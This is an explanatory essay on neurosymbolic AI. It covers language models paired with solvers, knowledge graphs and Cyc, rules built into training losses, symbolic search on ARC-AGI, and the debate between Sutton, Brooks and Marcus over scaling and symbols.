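A symbolic solver needs questions in formal language, so many hybrid systems use a language model to translate them from English and leave the reasoning to the solver. Lenat and Marcus illustrate both the strength and the weakness of this method with the sentences "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king and most of them have different mothers.

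Suppose somebody writes that every Swede has a king, that Anna and Björn are Swedes, and asks whether the two must have the same king. A good translation would be:

- There is a person *k* such that, for every Swede *y*, *k* is the king of *y*.
- Anna is a Swede, and Björn is a Swede.

To prove that someone is king of both Anna and Björn, the solver assumes that nobody is. By the first statement, a suitable person exists, so the solver names that person K. Anna is a Swede, so K is her king, and K is Björn's king for the same reason. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes.

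The sentence about mothers needs its parts in a different order:

- For every Swede *y*, there is a person *m* such that *m* is the mother of *y*.

The solver again assumes that nobody is the mother of both. This time it finds a consistent situation in which Anna and Björn have different mothers, so they need not share one.

If the language model had translated the second sentence the same way as the first, the solver would have validly derived that all Swedes have the same mother. Choosing the right translation requires some knowledge of families and monarchies. This is the same problem as Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, and the solver can't help because it never receives the English sentence.

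In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short Python program for each of a set of school word problems. It solved 72% of them, compared with 66% when it reasoned in words. When they replaced the numbers with much larger ones, the model solved 61% with programs and 23% in words. The stories were the same, so most of the difference came from arithmetic.

The translation matters more in logic puzzles. Liangming Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM in 2023. The system has a language model translate a puzzle, passes the translation to a solver and lets the model try again if the solver reports an error. It did about 18% better on average than the same models reasoning step by step in words. On puzzles from American law-school entrance exams, though, only about a third of GPT-4's first translations ran, and roughly 40% of those gave the wrong answer.

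The same year, Theo Olausson and colleagues compared GPT-4 reasoning in words with GPT-4 translating the text into logic for a theorem prover. On puzzles that a computer had generated from rules, the prover raised the score by 26 points. On puzzles that people had written, the two methods did about equally well but failed in different ways. When GPT-4 reasoned in words, it drew conclusions that didn't follow. When it used the prover, its translation often left out unstated knowledge that the proof needed, the kind that Lenat's team spent four decades typing in.

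Translating a text into logic several times can reduce translation errors. Amazon sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies, such as its rules on parental leave. Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon described in 2025 how language models translate the same text more than once and a solver tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. When the system approved an answer as following from the policy, it was right more than 99% of the time. Because it is so cautious, it also fails to confirm some correct answers. Comparing translations can't catch a misunderstanding that they all share.

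None of this supplies a causal model. A solver given the kidney stone table would adjust for a later infection as readily as for stone size, unless someone specified which adjustment was right.

### Looking facts up in a graph

A knowledge graph can supply facts that a language model never learned, such as those in a company's own records. Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob tested this in 2023 with questions about an insurer's database. When GPT-4 wrote queries directly for the database, 16% of the answers were right. When the researchers described the same data as a graph of named things and their relations, 54% were right.

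In a follow-up, Allemang and Sequeda also used the graph's ontology to check each query. For example, if the ontology specifies that agents sell policies and the model writes a query for policies that sold an agent, a program can detect the error and prompt the model to correct it. This raised accuracy to 72%. The system responded that it didn't know in another 8% of cases and was wrong in the remaining 20%.

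In this case the symbolic part does help to interpret the question. A database column may have a name that only the people who built the database understand, and a model could not learn what the column contains from general text. But people had to write the graph's explanations, which cover only one company's terms. All three researchers worked for a firm that sells such graphs. The tests also used a 2023 model, so the benefit may be smaller today.

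LinkedIn's engineers linked past customer complaints into a graph so that a language model could find similar cases and suggest a solution. Zhentao Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the median time to resolve a complaint was about five hours for employees who used the system and seven for those who didn't. In a separate test, searching the graph found the relevant cases more often than searching the plain text. But the trial compared the system with having no such tool, so it can't show how much of the two-hour difference was due to the graph.

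*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* points out that the commercially successful knowledge graphs have avoided everyday common sense. Lenat and Marcus wanted to fill that gap by combining language models with Cyc.

### Joining a language model to Cyc

Lenat and Marcus suggested in 2023 that Cyc and language models could make up for each other's weaknesses. Cyc would check what a language model produced and reject falsehoods. It would also derive millions or billions of common-sense statements for future models to train on. During a conversation, it could draw conclusions from what the user had said and pass them to the model to put into English. It could also justify an answer step by step, with a source for each piece of knowledge.

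In return, the language model would help Cyc read English. Lenat and Marcus tried this by asking GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular date. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the blue object and left out "you". Several relations had the wrong names or the wrong number of parts. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called the translation "absolutely garbage" in Scientific American's article.

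Lenat and Marcus were more hopeful. They thought that repairing a garbled translation might be easier for Cyc than starting from English. They also noticed that Cyc could already turn CycL into English fairly well, so it could generate English sentences with known CycL translations, have the model translate them back, and correct the model's mistakes. This is a clever way to get training data, similar to how AlphaGeometry's engine generated its own examples.

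No working combination of Cyc and a language model appears to be public. Cyc remains closed to outsiders, so other researchers have taken up the ideas without it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts Lenat and Marcus's list of 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, but it calls Cyc proprietary and complex and proposes s(CASP), a much smaller reasoning program that handles rules with exceptions.

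Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) come closest to the plan for reading in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*. Their program analyses sentences with a hand-built dictionary and ontology. When a word is missing from the dictionary, a language model generates a candidate entry, and the program automatically checks it against the ontology. They have reported only an initial experiment.

An automatic check of this type catches category errors but misses other false statements. If the ontology requires that only animals eat, and that they eat physical things, the program will reject "gravel eats otters" but accept "otters eat gravel". Cyc's staff checked new statements by hand for this reason. A better language model would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also benefit less from a knowledge base.

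The strongest remaining reason to build the hybrid is its explanations, since a language model's account of its own reasoning may not match what happened inside the network. This would matter in medicine, where the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to look for patients who qualified for studies.

### Finding patients for a trial

Hospitals are now trying newer hybrids on the same task. The task suits them well because clinical trials admit patients by explicit rules about things like age and earlier treatments, but much of the information is in doctors' free-text notes. A language model can read the notes directly, which Cyc could not do.

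At a cancer conference in October 2026, So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania presented a study of a neurosymbolic system that screened prostate cancer patients for a national phase III trial, the last stage of testing before approval. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026), the system made screening more efficient and identified a more diverse group of eligible patients. The increase in diversity is plausible, since staff who search by hand may overlook patients whose records are harder to read, but the summary gives no figures for either improvement. The study followed a single group of patients forward in time, a design that can show that a new workflow works but not whether the symbolic part made any difference. To find that out, the hospital would have to run the same language model on the same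 records without the rules.

### Putting a rule into the training goal

The hybrids described so far keep the network and the symbolic program separate. Some researchers have instead tried to make a network learn a rule by building the rule into the loss, a measure of the network's error that training is meant to reduce.

DeepProbLog, which researchers at the University of Leuven in Belgium published in 2018, does this with probabilities. Its standard exercise is to learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of pictures when the only label is the sum of the two digits. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the digits can only be 0, 1 or 2, and the label for one pair is 2. The network's current guesses are:

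| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second picture | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The rule of addition allows three ways to get 2, which are 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0. The program adds up their probabilities:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39

The loss is −ln(0.39), or 0.94, and would be 0 if the network were certain of a correct combination. Training changes the network to increase the 0.39, mainly by raising the probability that both pictures show a 1, since that increases it fastest. That may be the wrong reading of this pair, but training on other pairs will correct it, because a sum of 0 can only come from two 0s and a sum of 4 only from two 2s. Over many pairs the network learns to read all the digits, though nobody labelled any of them.

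Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is that every otter is a mammal, and the network gives a picture 0.9 for "otter" and 0.6 for "mammal". One common formula for the truth of "if *a* then *b*" is 1 − *a* + *ab*, which gives 1 − 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64. The shortfall from 1, which is 0.36, adds to the loss that training reduces.

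The network can do that by becoming more confident that the animal is a mammal or less confident that it is an otter. With these numbers, the formula pushes "mammal" up a little over twice as hard as it pushes "otter" down. If the picture does show an otter, the push down on "otter" makes the network worse. Emile van Krieken and colleagues analysed this problem in detail and found that the choice of formula can make a large difference to what a network learns from the same rule.

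Rules can help a network when training examples are scarce or wrong. In 2017 Ivan Donadello, Serafini and Garcez gave a network rules about which objects can be parts of which others, and it recognised objects in photographs better, even when some of its training labels were false. Jiayuan Mao got a similar benefit by combining a network that recognises coloured objects in a picture with a symbolic program that answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while her system needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with 1% of the 700,000. Like Winograd's blocks, her pictures show a small world in which someone can define every term.

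These methods have stayed small for several reasons. People have to write the rules, as with expert systems. The number of combinations can also grow very quickly. There are 100 pairs of numbers that add up to 99 and 10,000 that add up to 9,999, and in later comparisons DeepProbLog ran out of time on four-digit sums. Van Krieken and colleagues reached 15 digits in 2023 by training a second network to approximate the calculation. A rule in the loss also only discourages violations during training, so the finished network can still break it, whereas a solver that checks each answer rejects any violation.

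Attempts to teach networks deduction itself have had mixed results. *Some Advances in Neurosymbolic AI Related to Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (Hitzler, 2026) lists encouraging results from 2021 and discouraging ones from 2025, when Hitzler and his colleagues published a paper on the task with the phrase "a Hard Deep Learning Problem" in its title. Meanwhile, large language models learned a great deal from text about addition and about categories such as otters and mammals, without anyone adding rules to their loss function.

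### Search without a network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how far a program can get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, takes a test called ARC-AGI. Each task consists of two to six pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks have the same rule. Most people can solve most of the tasks, usually in a few minutes.

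AlexNot looks for the shortest description of the examples. Suppose the hidden rule is to flip the grid from left to right and turn red squares blue. A program could reproduce three example pairs by storing every square of every answer, which would take hundreds of entries, or it could store two instructions, "flip" and "recolour", and no corrections. AlexNot chooses the second because it is much shorter, and a short program that fits all the examples is also more likely to work on the next grid. It finds such programs by making many variations on its best candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, for example by detecting symmetry.

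AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the test's second version. The third-placed entry in the 2025 contest scored a similar 12.64% on a private set of tasks. AlexNot used only 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task, costing $0.000035. It reached 31.53% when combined with NVARC, the neural network that won the contest with 24%. A program that encodes a rule and a network that produces the answer directly tend to solve different tasks, so the combination can do better than either.

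The best general models now score far higher than both. ARC Prize's *Results*, the organisers' list of scores, puts GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. These scores may come from different tasks than AlexNot's, but that can't explain a gap of 80 points. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They argue that symbolic search takes little compute and that people can read every rule it finds.

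They have also applied the method to equations that describe how something changes over time, and report that a second version of AlexNot rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements. In the experiments of Vafa and colleagues, a network trained on millions of simulated orbits had failed to find Newton's law. The comparison favors AlexNot because its designers chose the building blocks for its equations, which ruled out most nonsensical formulas in advance. An equation that fits measurements may also fail when someone intervenes in the system, for the same reason that a log of two lamps doesn't reveal the wiring. But because the equation is short and explicit, a scientist can work out what it predicts for an experiment nobody has tried, and test the prediction.

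## Why do researchers disagree about which side was right?

Researchers mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what it proves. Hand-written knowledge never led to a program that could read ordinary English well, large neural networks got much further, and many of the best systems of 2026 combine a network with a solver, a proof checker or a program that runs code. Part of the dispute is about facts, especially how far networks can improve just by getting bigger. Much of the rest is about definitions and credit, and most participants have a career or a company at stake.

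### The bitter lesson

Both camps often refer to a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made four observations about 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often built their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it stops helping, and can even hold back progress.
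4. The breakthrough eventually comes from a method that uses more computing, through search or learning.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computing. During a typical project the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period computing gets much cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the program built on human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program that searched huge numbers of moves beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to write down how people understand chess. Sutton describes similar cases in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

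Sutton's essay criticizes attempts to write down the contents of a mind, such as simple theories of space and objects. People often quote it against symbolic AI in general, but the chess program it cites was also symbolic, since it worked through explicit positions using explicit rules. The criticism applies well to Cyc, but not to a solver that searches for a hospital rota.

His examples are also tasks where a program can practise or search almost without limit and success is easy to measure. More computing would not have shown which kidney stone operation was better, because the hospital's table lacked information about what affects what.

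The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people had only moved their ingenuity into designing the networks and labelling the training examples. For example, the image-labelling networks of the time had a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. But they lacked people's sense of colour, and one of them misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including human design work and electricity.

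Later work went against Brooks's example of built-in assumptions. In 2020 Google researchers cut pictures into patches and gave them to the type of network used for language, with almost nothing about pictures built in. It did worse than the older networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million. His point about cost has held up better, since only a few organisations can pay for the largest networks.

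### Sutton's view of language models

Supporters of ever larger language models often cite Sutton's essay, but he doesn't share their view. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that the models use massive computing but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge", because people wrote the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models will be overtaken as Cyc was, although they learned from text and people entered Cyc's knowledge by hand.

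Sutton also denied that language models have world models, arguing that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel replied that developers can start with a language model and then train it by trial and reward, as they did with the models that won gold at the mathematics olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of each step but has to learn how the physical world responds. He agreed that nothing in principle rules out starting with human knowledge. In his experience, though, researchers who did so became attached to it and lost to people with more scalable methods.

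In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They improved enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite. They also stop learning when their developers release them, because their parameters no longer change. Javed acknowledged an exception, the coding company Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model from what users do. Sutton and Javed had founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in this criticism.

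Sutton's objection that language models have no goals applies to their first stage of training, when they only predict text. It applies less to a model that developers then train to write programs, because the model runs each program and gets a reward if it works. His objection that language models don't learn after release still applies to most of them.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat, has called since the 1990s for systems that combine neural networks with symbols. In a 2001 book he argued that a mind needs variables, structured representations in which "horse rides astronaut" differs from "astronaut rides horse", and a way to keep records of individuals separate from general categories.

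Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, claimed that the industry had quietly come to accept his view. From 2023, OpenAI let its models write and run Python programs.

Marcus gives the example of ChatGPT drawing a small crossword grid without running any code. The words across were fine, but ChatGPT listed one of the words down as "REACT" when the letters in that column spelled "RCRCT". OpenAI's o3 wrote a program instead and produced proper grids. Marcus also cites a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, in which gains on a difficult exam from extra training levelled off, but scores jumped when the model could use tools.

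He saw this as a defeat for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2018 Hinton had compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

Marcus went further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. One file has 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points where if-then rules determine what the program does. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

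The leaked code can't show this. Almost all software contains if-then rules, and counting them doesn't tell us how much they help.

### Who did the work?

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes it in almost the opposite way. He says in The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* (2026) that his team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. He estimates that the rules and prompts they build around a model improve its performance by perhaps 10 to 20%, and that the next model usually wipes out the gain. No part of the program was more than about six months old. The programmer Simon Willison reported a few months later that the team had cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80%.

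Cherny works for the company that sells the model, but his account of the first version is informative. He gave the model a tool for running commands on his computer and asked what music he was listening to. The model wrote a script that looked it up in his music player. Cherny hadn't written a rule for music and hadn't expected the model to find the answer.

Marcus writes that developers build in the ability to run code "rather than learning it". They do build the software that runs the model's program and returns the result. But the model learned from examples how to write programs, and developers train it further to use tools.

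If somebody asks a model for 48,317 × 9,264, it can write a one-line program for Python to run. Python does the multiplication, following rules that people wrote, and returns 447,608,688. The network interprets the question, selects Python and writes the program. It might get a digit wrong if it did the multiplication itself, and Python has nothing to run until the network writes the program. A reliable answer depends on both, so it makes no sense to ask which one deserves the credit.

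In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the article a surrender by Marcus. If giving a model Python counts as a win for his side, the commenter wrote, then the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another answered that the real question was whether leading researchers had dismissed the need for symbols. Marcus has a good case on that narrower point. Hinton did dismiss the need for symbols, and Marcus did not invent his position afterwards, since he had proposed combining deep learning with symbolic systems in 2018.

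The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues use the same facts to argue against language models. They hold that the models propose explanations without checking them against reality, unless other systems help them, "which only proves the point". Their claim is about the network alone, and it may be right. But if success with tools and failure without them both count against the network, no result with tools could count in its favour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply about networks that implement a symbol system had the same weakness.

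### What counts as symbolic

Marcus uses "symbolic" for nearly everything that works by explicit rules, including ordinary computer code and search. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI test, also counts a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. Sutton cares about whether people wrote the knowledge in by hand. He told *Nature* in 2025, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", which treats the two as nearly the same thing. They often come apart:

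| Component | Symbolic, for Marcus? | Does Sutton's argument count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledge base that people wrote, such as Cyc | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-written if-then rules around a network | Yes | Yes |
| Search through possible moves | Yes | No, he recommends search |
| A program that a network writes and Python runs | Yes | Mostly not, since the network learned to write it |

Both sides can claim AlphaGo as a success. Marcus and Chollet count it as neurosymbolic because it combines neural networks with search. Sutton felt vindicated by AlphaGo and by its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without examples of human games.

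Some researchers find the quarrel pointless. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called herself "a magpie" who will use anything that improves her robots. She thinks symbols can help a system apply knowledge in new situations, but calls Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

### Whether scaling will remove the errors

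The factual disagreement is about scaling, which means giving the same kind of network more data and computing power. In 2022 Marcus argued that scaling would not stop language models from making false statements and reasoning badly. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, that later models no longer made most of the errors Marcus had listed earlier. Marcus agreed that any given answer was now more likely to be right, but said the underlying problem remained.

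The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how both sides could be right. The player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger ring on a smaller one. With *n* rings this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In 2025 Apple researchers found that language models without access to code broke down at around eight rings, which need 255 moves.

If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve the puzzle with eight rings in only about 8% of attempts. At 99.9%, it will succeed in 77%. So scaling can turn failure into success by making errors rarer. But 20 rings take over a million moves, and to succeed nine times out of ten the model could make only one error in about ten million moves. A program of a few lines solves the puzzle with any number of rings, and other researchers found that models did much better when they could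 write such a program.

A model that checks its own work doesn't need to be this accurate at each step, and few everyday questions need a million exact steps. But for long calculations, a tool is better than a larger network, and nobody at the leading laboratories seems to dispute this in practice.

The evidence on other errors is harder to interpret. In The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* (2025), Marcus cited Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but in his view was only moderately better. Scores have kept rising since then. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better than GPT-5.5 on the harder CausalDS exam. But developers change several things between models, including the data, the amount of trial-and-reward training and the use of tools. They publish little about each, so outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement came from scale alone.

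### What researchers say in surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the most-quoted survey with a report by a panel of 24 researchers. TechSpot reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence. Scientific American adds that most respondents expected human-level AI to need to rely heavily on symbolic AI.

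These are answers to different questions, and only one of them favours Marcus. The 76% were judging all current approaches, and the question didn't mention symbols. Sutton would presumably have answered "unlikely" too, because he thinks language models are the wrong starting point, but he also thinks adding symbols is a mistake. Neither question was about understanding language.

About two-thirds of those who answered worked in universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and 53% were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that only 19% worked for companies. With 475 answers, chance alone would shift the 76% by only about four points either way, so who chose to answer matters more. Academics rarely have the computing power to train the largest models, which may make them more sceptical of scaling, while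 company researchers have reasons to be optimistic about it.

Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, works at IBM, which invests in hybrids. *Beyond big models*, an article by Brodsky on IBM's site, quotes her as saying that some models solve olympiad problems but fail at simple arithmetic. That was a fair criticism in early 2025. The survey came before language models won olympiad gold and proved major open problems, so the same people might answer differently now. Experts have been wrong in both directions before. Bar-Hillel was far too pessimistic about machine translation, and Lenat was far too optimistic about Cyc.

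### Was the contest fair?

Marcus argues that symbolic systems never got a fair chance, because researchers developed most of them when data and computing were scarce. He also blames Hinton's influence for steering money away from hybrid systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, has similarly criticised the vast investment in scaling because nobody made a comparable effort to understand how the networks work.

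Funding has been unequal. Cyc cost about $200 million over four decades, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. But symbolic AI was generously funded in the 1980s, neural networks had little funding for a long time before they came back, and both approaches had access to cheaper computing.

Cyc could not have made much use of more computing power, because a faster computer doesn't write statements about everyday life and helps less with reasoning than one might expect. If an inference engine has ten ways to continue at each step, a machine 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Solvers, which industry adopted, did benefit from better computers as well as better methods. Marcus's complaint is therefore more convincing for hybrids, which few people tried to build on a large scale before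 the 2020s. Hybrids may also need different chips, according to Scientific American, since today's AI chips suit neural networks.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus describes a recent study in which Timothy Duggan and colleagues found that a hybrid used nearly 100 times less energy than a purely neural system. But Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built their hybrid for that particular job. Brooks's rule applies here as well, so the comparison should also include the time people spent on the design.

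A fair test would give two teams the same language model, the same budget and the same set of unseen tasks. One team would spend the money on adding symbolic parts, and the other on further training. Both could use ordinary tools such as Python, since nobody now proposes to do without them. The organisers would repeat the test with each new generation of models. Cherny's account predicts that the first team's advantage will disappear within a generation or two, and Marcus's predicts that it will last. The result might well differ from task to task.
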